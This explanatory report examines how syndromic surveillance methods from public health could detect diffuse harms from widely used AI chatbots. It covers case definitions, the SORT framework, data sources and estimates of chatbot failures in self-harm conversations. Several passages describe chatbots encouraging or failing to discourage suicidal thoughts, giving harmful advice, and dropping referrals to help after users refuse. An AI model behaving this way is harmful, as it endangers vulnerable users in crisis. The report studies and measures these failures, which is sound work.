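# Early detection of societal harms from deployed AI

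## What syndromic surveillance is and why AI harms might need it

Syndromic surveillance is the continuous monitoring of early, non-specific signs of harm, before diagnoses or confirmed cases are available. Public health departments developed it to catch disease outbreaks. They count things that tend to rise when people fall ill, such as emergency visits for fever or sales of diarrhoea medicine, and look for days when the count is higher than expected. A high count gives officials a reason to investigate, but it does not identify a disease or even prove that there is one.

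In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed applying methods from epidemiology to the harm that AI systems do once very large numbers of people use them. Some of that harm may be diffuse, meaning spread so thinly over so many people that no single case reveals it. Syndromic surveillance is a natural candidate for detecting such harm because it never depended on recognising single cases. Whether it would work for AI harms is less clear, and depends on how the method works in practice.

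### Emergency visits in New York

New York City's health department started its electronic system in November 2001. *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues) describes the first year, in which 39 emergency departments recorded 2.5 million visits. Each morning an analyst collected the previous day's records, which included the patient's age, sex and home zip code, the time of the visit, and the "chief complaint", a short free-text note of what the patient said was wrong. A program searched the notes for key words and put each visit into one group, or syndrome. "SOB" (shortness of breath) counted as respiratory. "Sneeze" and "stuffy" counted as a common cold, which the department kept separate so that colds would not dominate the respiratory figures.

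For each syndrome, the department compared the last one to three days with the two weeks before and treated a rise as an alarm if it was unlikely to be due to chance. An epidemiologist reviewed the results every day. After an alarm, staff identified which hospitals had seen the extra patients, checked the notes for coding mistakes (the program had filed "denies fever" under fever), and phoned the emergency departments to ask whether they had noticed anything.

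On 25 December 2001, at the start of the flu season, the count of emergency visits for respiratory illness set off a citywide alarm. Laboratories reported a rise in positive flu tests two weeks later, and the doctors who report flu-like illness to the city reported a rise three weeks after the alarm. When Heffernan and colleagues later arranged the laboratory tests by the date patients had fallen ill, the rise in positive tests coincided with the rise in emergency visits. The alarm came first because the records of emergency visits arrived sooner than the test results. This kind of early warning is most useful where the usual reports are slow.

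### The basic measures

An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly because it should change when the harm does. In New York, daily respiratory visits were an indicator. Five more terms describe how well a system built on indicators performs, and the table gives a number for each.

The baseline figures are from an alarm in February 2004, described in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* by Balter, Weiss and colleagues. The lead time is from the 2001 flu alarm. The three middle rows are illustrative calculations for a hypothetical program that sorts 10,000 visits, of which 100 are real cases. They use a sensitivity of about 47% and a specificity of about 92%, the rates that *Syndromic Surveillance*, a 2025 review by Getsova and Rangelova, gives for emergency department data.

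| Measure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The level of an indicator expected if the harm were not emerging | 1,487 vomiting cases expected; 1,803 observed |
| Sensitivity | The share of real cases that the method catches | 47 of 100, or 47% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged | 9,108 of 9,900, or 92% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged cases that are real | 47 of 839, or about 6% |
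| Lead time | How much earlier the warning comes than the harm would otherwise have been noticed | 2 weeks |

The fourth row surprises people. At a specificity of 92%, the program wrongly flags 8% of the 9,900 healthy visitors, which makes 792 wrong flags and only 47 correct ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 visits were real cases, the same program would flag 470 correctly and 720 wrongly, and its positive predictive value would be about 40%. The likelihood that a flag is correct therefore depends on how common the harm already is, and early detection means looking while the harm is rare. The same measures apply to whole alarms as well as to single records.

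### Origins, scale and record

The idea goes back to Milwaukee in 1993, when a parasite in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. Only afterwards did anyone discover that sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance* recounts. What brought in the money was the fear of bioterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. (It was alert clinicians and laboratory technicians who recognised the anthrax, according to the review *Biosurveillance*, and West Nile virus two years before it.)

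Syndromic surveillance systems are now routine. In the United States, 85% of emergency departments send data to the national programme, often within 24 hours of a visit, and the programme receives more than 10.2 million electronic messages a day, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *About NSSP* page. In England, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) tracks emergency visits, appointments with family doctors and calls to the NHS 111 advice line. UKHSA warns users on its *Syndromic surveillance* page that the data show trends against past levels and cannot be used to estimate how many people have a condition.

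Syndromic surveillance has a mixed record. Getsova and Rangelova found many studies in which syndromic indicators detected outbreaks two to fourteen days before laboratory reporting. According to the Florida Department of Health's *ESSENCE-FL* (2026), the state's system identified 14% of the dengue cases reported there in 2025 and 140 carbon monoxide poisonings after hurricanes Helene and Milton.

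Balter and colleagues were much less favourable about New York's system after reviewing 236 alarms for vomiting and diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. Of the 98 citywide alarms, 73 fell within annual norovirus and rotavirus outbreaks. None of the 138 local alarms led to the discovery of an outbreak. Over the same period, the health department learned of 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks by other means, and the system detected none of them as they happened. In 36 of the 49, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so better statistics would not have helped. Balter and colleagues concluded that the system had worked more as a back-up to traditional reporting than as an early warning.

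Issues in Science and Technology argues that syndromic surveillance may give useful warning only for a narrow range of outbreak sizes, because a small outbreak is hidden by daily variation and a very large one is obvious without statistics. On the evidence so far, the method is good at detecting broad increases and tracking them, but poor at finding small local ones.

### Beyond infection

Health departments soon used the same data to track other health problems. Heffernan and colleagues were already tracking heat illness, dog bites, suicide and drug overdoses. Substance use, violence and injury were among the main themes of a February 2026 symposium, summarised in CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection*.

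People usually notice a new illness first and then use syndromic data to track it, as they did with the lung injuries that vaping caused in 2019. On 1 August, epidemiologists in Wisconsin asked their counterparts in Kansas to search emergency records for similar patients, and Kansas identified its first case on 30 August, according to CDC's *Kansas Uses Syndromic Data to Improve EVALI Case Reporting*. The CDC and the states worked out how to search the records only after cases had begun to come in, but they could then follow the injury's spread almost day by day.

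The proposal closest to AI harm came from Scales (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Developing Syndromic Surveillance Systems*. He wanted early warning of "social epidemics", meaning sudden or unexpected changes in social conditions that affect health, such as isolation, addiction, poverty, unstable housing and lack of food. He argued that officials learn about these conditions mostly from costly surveys that come out once a year at best, whereas calls to 2-1-1, a North American helpline for social services, arrive daily. A lead of several months over a survey should be even more useful than a two-week lead over a laboratory.

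Scales acknowledged three obstacles, all of which also apply to AI. First, private companies hold much of the data and can withdraw it at any time. Second, the meaning of a record is often uncertain. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, ran into trouble partly because a search for "influenza" may come from a child writing a school report. Third, nobody had settled who would have to respond to an alarm about loneliness, or with what budget. Scales was arguing for a system that did not yet exist, so his paper supports little more than the idea's plausibility.

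### Three harms that could stay invisible

A teenager who has stopped sleeping may seek help from a chatbot every night and never mention the problem to a parent or doctor. Misinformation can spread when a man forwards his family a confident but false post about a vaccine, written by AI. Dependence on AI can look ordinary, as when an office worker who used to write her own reports can no longer start one without a chatbot's draft.

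None of these would make anyone raise an alarm, which is a problem because even a rare harm could affect many people. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of American adults, or roughly 150 million people, used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. If, for illustration, this use left one in 10,000 of them seriously worse off each year, that would be 15,000 people. The United States has about 3,000 counties, so the average county would have five such cases a year, scattered among everyone who is unwell for other reasons. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that general-purpose AI has reached billions of users worldwide. At the same rate, each billion users would add 100,000 cases a year.

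Testing before release would almost certainly miss an effect of this size. In a trial with 1,000 volunteers, the expected number of cases would be 0.1. Tests that grade a model's answers can also miss harm that comes from relying on those answers for a year, because every answer may be acceptable on its own. Parikh and colleagues similarly criticize existing experiments on AI's effects, most of which give people one specific task and measure the outcome soon afterwards. They compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

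Mengesha and colleagues point out another problem with reports of single incidents. Incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms drawn mostly from the news, contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few chronic, diffuse ones. The news covers a death after long conversations with a chatbot, but not a slow fall in calls to a youth helpline.

New York's experience is more encouraging than it first appears, because a diffuse harm resembles the citywide flu, which the system detected, more than the outbreak at one school, which it missed. However, Heffernan and colleagues tuned their method to rises that happen within one to three days, which made it somewhat less sensitive to anything that builds for a week or more, and a change in how people write or whom they confide in could take years.

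### Why timing matters

Slow harm has time to become entrenched, meaning that it settles at a lasting level and becomes hard to reverse. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have arranged their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

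Once people are in the habit of using AI, institutions could adapt to that habit and remove the alternative. If fewer pupils visit the school counsellor because they talk to chatbots, the school might cut the counsellor's hours, so that a pupil who would rather see a person no longer can. A firm whose staff draft everything with AI might set deadlines that an employee who wants to write unaided cannot meet.

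*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an AI harm into six phases. The phase it calls "endemic and unmitigated" is close to entrenchment. The harm stays at a high level, even after allowing for the amount of AI use, and has become a routine feature of the system. In later phases, controls bring the harm down again, so an entrenched harm need not be permanent.

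Surveillance can help with only one side of the dilemma. It may provide evidence sooner, but early evidence is weak, and somebody has to act on it. Acting on weak evidence is tolerable for norovirus because the response is mild. Balter and colleagues describe little more than reminders to wash hands and keep sick children at home. Restricting a product that hundreds of millions of people use is harder to justify when the alarm is ambiguous. The case for early warning is therefore much stronger where there is a mild response to try first.

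### Where the analogy is weak

Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems to pathogens because both act on populations of unknown size, exposure to both is hard to measure, and reporting of the harm is patchy. All three similarities are gaps in the data, but AI systems and pathogens themselves are much less alike.

AI harms have no pathogen, so no laboratory test can confirm them. After the alarm of February 2004, New York sent specimen kits to five clinics. Only five samples were fit for virus testing and the results took six weeks, but four of the samples contained a norovirus, so the city had an answer. If calls to a youth helpline fall, the cause might be chatbots, a rival helpline, or young people being happier that year, and no specimen can show which. The lack of a test also undermines the measures in the table, because nobody can calculate sensitivity or positive predictive value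 without an independent way of knowing which cases are real.

People also disagree about what counts as harm from AI, whereas they agree that norovirus is harmful. The sleepless teenager may be getting help she would never have asked a person for, and the office worker may be glad to be rid of her reports. Parikh and colleagues expect AI to be good for some people and bad for others, possibly with benefits at moderate use and harm at the extremes. A rise in AI use, unlike a rise in fever, is therefore not necessarily bad news.

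Finally, exposure to AI is nearly universal. Epidemiologists use "exposure" to mean the contact that gives a harm the opportunity to occur, which here is using AI or coming into contact with its output. Parikh and colleagues separate personal exposure, such as talking to a chatbot, from ambient exposure, which reaches people whether they choose it or not. Someone who has never opened a chatbot still reads posts that AI selected, and AI may decide their insurance claim. One update to a model can change the exposure of millions of people on the same day, wherever they live. New York could compare one neighbourhood with another, but there may be no neighbourhood unexposed to AI to use for comparison.

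## Defining the harm to count and the use to compare it with

To measure whether chatbots are making vulnerable people worse, someone first has to decide which people and which chatbots to include, what "worse" means, and what period to cover. Each choice changes the result, so it is best to make these choices before looking at the data. Health departments face the same task when they start to monitor something new, and they record their choices in a case definition, which is a rule for deciding whether a record counts as an instance of the harm.

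### How health agencies write a case definition

*Developing, Evaluating, and Disseminating Definitions for Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice* (Kumar, Adekoya and colleagues, 2019) sets out a procedure for writing definitions to search hospital records. The people writing a definition first decide what it is for, and whether they would rather miss real cases or include false ones. Then they assemble diagnosis codes, key words to search for in the free text, and negations, which are phrases that exclude a record. Negations are useful because a search for "flu", for example, also finds "reflux". Finally, they read the records the search finds and mark each one as probable, ruled out or undetermined.

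Their worked example was visits related to suicide. In one round of review, all 28 records containing the letters "suci", a typing error for "suicide", were probable cases. The words "life" and "end" together found seven records, of which only three were probable cases, so the committee excluded notes about end-of-life care. They also dropped "go on", which found 13 records but no probable cases. After several rounds, 94% of the records that the search found were probable cases. This percentage, called the positive predictive value, doesn't measure how many suicidal patients the search missed, because it covers only the records found.

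A new definition can greatly change a count. The CDC (2022) narrowed its definition of a suicide attempt to leave out self-harm without suicidal intent. When Ohio and Rhode Island applied a draft of the new definition to their 2021 emergency visits, they counted 41% and 48% fewer cases, respectively, than under the old definition for the same visits.

Definitions also differ in the uses they suit. *Congenital Syphilis v1 Definition Factsheet & Technical Brief* (Womack, Pagaoa and colleagues, 2025) rates trend monitoring as its definition's primary use, early outbreak detection as secondary and finding individual cases as tertiary, and says the definition is not intended for emergent conditions. The search covers diagnosis codes and 21 spellings of "syphilis" in the records of children under five, but no symptoms, so it depends on somebody having already named the disease. Up to 60% of infected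 infants look normal on examination, and a code may mean only that a baby was exposed in the womb. Such errors distort a trend little if they stay about the same from month to month. Definitions of AI harms should carry similar grades, because one that can show a change over a year may be useless for raising an alarm within a week.

### From a worry to a question

For AI, Mengesha and colleagues propose a format called SORT, which has four parts:

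- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes the subject to the harm.
- Risk event: the harm to count.
- Timeframe: the period over which to count it.

Together they form the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" A case definition covers only the risk event. SORT adds the subject and the opportunity, which define the exposure to compare the harm with.

Their main example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts or fails to discourage them. This measure counts conversations rather than people, so it includes a conversation in which the user ignored a bad reply but leaves out a user whose life went wrong after months of polite and acceptable replies.

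A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help. A search of incident reports would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or nonfatal attempts, which suggests that the question should be broader.

### Why counts alone mislead

The number of reported harms is a product of three things:

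reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm is reported

Suppose that use of a chatbot triples, each use becomes half as harmful, and journalists become twice as likely to report a case. Reports then triple, even though total harm has risen by only 50% and each use is safer than before.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. The chances of passing each step multiply, so if half the cases that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

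Searches by Mengesha and colleagues show how erratic the counts are. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database, which is built from submitted reports, for cases that fitted the self-harm question. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the model's estimate of the number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the rise came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. A similar database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

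They therefore estimate exposure and harm separately, and combine the two trends into one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who remain exposed |
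| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue what seems to work |

These names describe how harm changes relative to use, not the total amount of harm. Reported crashes involving self-driving vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, so the trajectory is "mitigating" even though reported crashes nearly doubled. Abraham and colleagues also adjust for use in their phases of harm, where "rapid expansion" means that incidents are growing faster than deployment.

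The crash figures are unusually good because manufacturers must report crashes to a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers, with direct measurement of this kind at the top. The second tier is estimates that combine several partial sources, and the third is ranges supplied by experts. In the lowest tier, they abstain from giving an estimate because the experts cannot agree or the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

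Mengesha and colleagues also decline to classify a trend when they cannot tell whether the harm or the use is rising faster. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people scammers approached with deepfakes. They labelled this trend "unclassifiable" and consider the label useful because it shows which data are missing.

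### Self-harm conversations in 2024 and 2025

For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues had no direct measurements of US chatbot use, so they estimated it from partial sources. They took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, assumed 18% were American, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. Their estimate for all chatbots was 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

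They then multiplied by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). To estimate how many of these conversations went badly, they used OpenAI's test results for its default models. They assumed that ChatGPT responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, and that every other chatbot responded badly at the same rates.

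| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

Harm per exposure fell while total harm grew, which makes the trajectory "mitigating". To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm total was probably within a factor of 2 of the truth, and each exposure total within a factor of 1.5. They drew many random combinations of values from those ranges and classified 58.6% of them as "mitigating", 31.6% as "unclassifiable" and 9.8% as "escalating".

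The 31.6% includes many draws in which harm per conversation changed, so it is not the chance that nothing changed. With the published formula and the rounded totals, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14%, and barely moves in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats the remaining 68% as classifiable, and calls everything else "unclassifiable". The percentages also depend heavily on the error factors, which were rough guesses. If the harm totals were uncertain by a factor of 3 instead of 2, the same formula would give about 39% "mitigating" and 49% "unclassifiable".

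### How well the result holds up

Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed failure rate, so dividing bad responses by conversations just gives that rate back. The 0.60 is the rate they assumed for 2024, and the 0.33 is the average of the three rates they assumed for 2025, weighted by use. The claim that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on how OpenAI graded its own models.

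Those grades are a poor guide to ordinary conversations because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to go wrong. It warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The figure of 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 is therefore probably much too high. Responses may still have improved. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory responses about self-harm by 65%, and failures on its automated test of difficult conversations fell from 23% to 9% between two versions of GPT-5. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that failures on two other self-harm tests fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11%. Failures fell by every measure, but the failure rate and the size of the fall depend on the test.

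Evidence from outside the company is less consistent. Futurism reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 and found harmful content in 63 of 120 responses, more than for the older GPT-4o. The group's prompts included direct requests for methods of self-harm, which differ from requests for support. Even so, the test found an increase in the same period in which Mengesha and colleagues assumed that failures had dropped from 60% to 20%.

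Whether chatbots appear to be getting safer can depend on which risk event is counted, such as missed crises or harmful advice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later GPT-5-mini, using a scoring tool from the Keemans' own firm. On a ten-point scale, the average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

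*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split across 17 chatbots from eight companies. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every conversation included at least one such suggestion, so the failure rate was zero if the risk event is never referring the user to help. But the average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped recommending help after fewer refusals.

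Giving up is not clearly a harm because, as Nepal and colleagues point out, nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. In their tests, the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply. The tests date from September 2026, so they cannot be used to correct figures for 2024 and 2025, but they make it hard to believe that one company's failure rate applies to every service.

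The claim that total harm grew has a different weak point, the number of users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. That is roughly 130 million people, so the 243 million weekly users cannot all be different people. In *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which draws on the same survey, the shares of adults who use each chatbot add up to 116%, so many people use several. Someone who uses three chatbots has three opportunities for a bad conversation, but counting that person three times assumes that the 0.15% rate holds separately on each.

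With harm per conversation falling from 0.60 to 0.33, total harm rises only if conversations grow by a factor of more than 1.8. The share of U.S. adults who use chatbots grew more slowly, from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), although the question's wording changed in between. If conversations had grown at the same pace, total harm in 2025 would have been at or below its 2024 level. But conversations may well have grown faster, since existing users can also use chatbots more often.

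Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, which compares annual totals, cannot detect a rise and fall within one year. On their assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024, 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The total for 2025 is higher than the total for 2024, even though the weekly number had fallen slightly below its January 2024 level by the end of 2025. Early warning therefore requires a timeframe much shorter than a year.

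### When biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that many errors of this kind don't affect trends, because a stable bias cancels when the analyst divides one year's total by another's. If the true rate of suicidal conversations were 0.30% in both years instead of 0.15%, both totals would double and exposure would still triple. This is correct, and a good reason to trust their trends more than their totals. But the bias cancels only if it is stable, and several things can change it.

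A measured rate of harm can change because the measuring instrument changes, as when the CDC rewrote its definition. OpenAI warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its tools keep changing. News interest can also, within days, raise the chance that a harm is reported. The mix of services matters too. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the share of users for whom the rates are guesses doubled. That alone would not have reversed the result. If other services had held 40% of users throughout 2025 and had kept failing 60% of the time, harm per conversation would still have fallen, to about 0.44.

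ChatGPT plausibly handled these conversations better by the end of 2025, but there is little evidence about other chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues gave their result medium confidence, which seems high.

Early cholesterol tests were too inaccurate for valid comparisons between populations until the CDC established a common reference method across more than 500 laboratories (Tempest-Walters, 2026, *Toward AI epidemiology*). Someone other than the developers could make chatbot measurements similarly comparable by running a fixed set of test conversations on every new model.

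### Draft definitions for three harms

The drafts below put changes in help-seeking, misinformation and dependence into the SORT format, with an added line for exclusions. They are starting points that nobody has validated.

| | Help-seeking | Misinformation | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | US residents aged 13 to 24 | Public posts about vaccines | US adults |
| Opportunity | Who tell a chatbot about serious distress | That AI wrote, wholly or partly | Who use a chatbot every day |
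| Risk event | And tell no person about it within 30 days | And that make a claim fact-checkers have rated false | And have tried to cut down and failed, at a cost to their work, health or relationships |
| Timeframe | Month | Week | Three months |
| Exclude | People who had already told someone | Satire, and posts that quote the claim to refute it | Heavy use without such a cost |

Under the help-seeking definition, the teenager who confides in a chatbot every night counts as a case only if she has told nobody else. A fall in calls to a youth helpline would be an indicator that cases might be rising, not a case itself.

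The misinformation definition relies on fact-checkers so that two people reading the same post will usually agree on whether it is misinformation. But it misses new falsehoods until somebody has checked them, and it cannot cover a message that someone forwards privately to family. It would suit trend monitoring much better than early detection.

Dependence is the hardest to define, because frequent use is not a harm in itself. The draft uses OpenAI's distinction between healthy engagement and attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It does not count an office worker who can no longer write a report without AI but is happy with that. For anyone who considers her lost skill a harm, a separate question would be better, because adding it to this one would raise the count even if people's use of AI had not changed.

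## Getting data from AI companies and public records

No single source has all the data needed to apply the draft definitions. An AI company can tell that a user confided serious distress to its chatbot, but not whether she told a person within 30 days. An emergency department has a record of her visit, but its notes rarely mention a chatbot. Researchers have begun to search psychiatric notes for such mentions. The sources also differ in how fast the data arrive and in who can withhold them.

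| Source | Usual delay | Covers | Main bias | Controlled by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage records | Hours inside the company, months outside it | Use of one company's products | Omits non-users and life outside the chat | The company |
| Incident databases | Days to years | Harms that somebody reported publicly | Favours sudden, dramatic events | Non-profit groups and the OECD |
| Mandatory reports | Days | Events that a law names | Omits whatever the legal definition omits | Regulators |
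| Health records | Often a day | People who seek care | Rarely mentions AI | Hospitals and health departments |
| Surveys | Weeks to months | A sample of everyone, including non-users | Relies on memory and candour | Whoever pays for them |
| Web traffic | Days | Visits to chatbot websites | Counts visits, not people, and misses much app use | Analytics firms |

Surveys are the only source here that can compare users with non-users. Parikh and colleagues liken relying on company data to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. In the national survey they use, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of graduates, so users are not typical of adults overall. But the survey had only 1,163 respondents. If 0.15% of adults had a serious problem, the sample would include about two of them, and reaching 100 would take nearly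 67,000 respondents. There is no good substitute for the companies' records when studying rare harms.

### How a company turns conversations into totals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the most detailed account of how to count things in private conversations without people reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that works as follows:

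1. It draws a sample of conversations.
2. An AI model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code handles simple questions, such as how many messages there were.
3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters. The sorting method, k-means, assigns each answer to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
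4. The tool discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
6. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

Suppose a user writes at three in the morning that she has not slept for a week and cannot tell her husband. The answer in step 2 might be "support with insomnia and distress". An analyst would see only a cluster with a similar title and its share of conversations.

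Tamkin and colleagues tested how well the tool sorted 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It chose the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and recognising a topic is easier than judging whether somebody came to harm. Running the tool on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a company could analyse a million every week for under $500.

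The tool has found patterns that were not visible in any single conversation. One was a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords, in which each request was acceptable by itself. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Outsiders get the version with these protections on, which is designed to discard rare patterns. Neither version can track users after a chat ends.

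The wording of the questions strongly affects the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The instructions for writing summaries also slightly favour descriptions of harm. Anthropic therefore recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option.

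For surveillance, it would be better still to skip the clusters, because the tool redraws them for each run and a cluster that appears in March may have no exact counterpart in April. A fixed multiple-choice question, whose answers the tool tallies, would produce a series that analysts could compare from week to week, provided the same model answered it each time. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving the tool to the latest Claude models, which is good for privacy, but a new model may answer the same question differently. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change in the series came from the switch.

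### What OpenAI has counted

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI, which published them on 27 October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, the figure Mengesha and colleagues used in their estimate. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these shares into 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The groups may overlap, so adding them together could count some people more than once.

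These figures are shares of active users whose conversations contained the signs, not diagnoses. OpenAI also gave shares of messages, which Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports as 0.05% for suicidal signs and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. Dividing the share of messages by the share of users suggests that users flagged for suicidal signs sent, on average, about a third as many flagged messages as a typical user sends in total. Many of these users probably sent more than one flagged message.

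Because the sign is so rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the figure. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who had shown no suicidal signs, those errors would account for 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points. Missed cases would make the figure too low. Interpreting the figure requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity, measured on real traffic. The error rates in OpenAI's system card can't be used for this because they measure the chatbot's replies, not the detector's accuracy.

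A weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly total, which could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI measured what the previous section called the opportunity for harm, not harm done by ChatGPT. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on anyone.

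One measurement cannot show a trend, and Platformer hoped for new figures within six months to a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new safeguards and reported more than 900 million weekly users, but gave no new prevalence figures. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, user growth alone would have increased the weekly number of people in the suicidal group by about 150,000. A surveillance system would need updated figures to show whether the share has risen or fallen.

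### What outside researchers can get

OpenAI does publish other data regularly through OpenAI Signals, a public collection of totals on how people use ChatGPT. It includes dashboards and downloadable files, and OpenAI says it updates the collection quarterly. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* lists 16 data files under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and cautions that some series, such as topics by US state, vary more because they rest on relatively few messages.

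The June release, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), uses the data to measure how people's use of ChatGPT changes after they sign up. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of users who had opened accounts since October 2025 and used a program to sort their messages into 53 task categories. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Other series track growth by region, language and probable gender.

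Signals could supply the exposure half of a monitoring question, which would be useful because Mengesha and colleagues could only estimate exposure roughly. However, the June release covers only individual plans and excludes users under 18, so it couldn't provide all the data needed for the draft definition of help-seeking, which starts at age 13. The sample of new accounts also excludes banned users. The release doesn't measure distress, dependence or any other harm. OpenAI has also invited selected economists to work with more detailed usage data, but the programme is about jobs and education, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Launches Economic Research Exchange, Structured Academic Access to AI Usage Data*.

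Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives monthly totals, frequent enough to follow a slow trend, and adds a user survey launched in April. But the companies still choose what to release. In Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), the AI researcher Anka Reuel says of their usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

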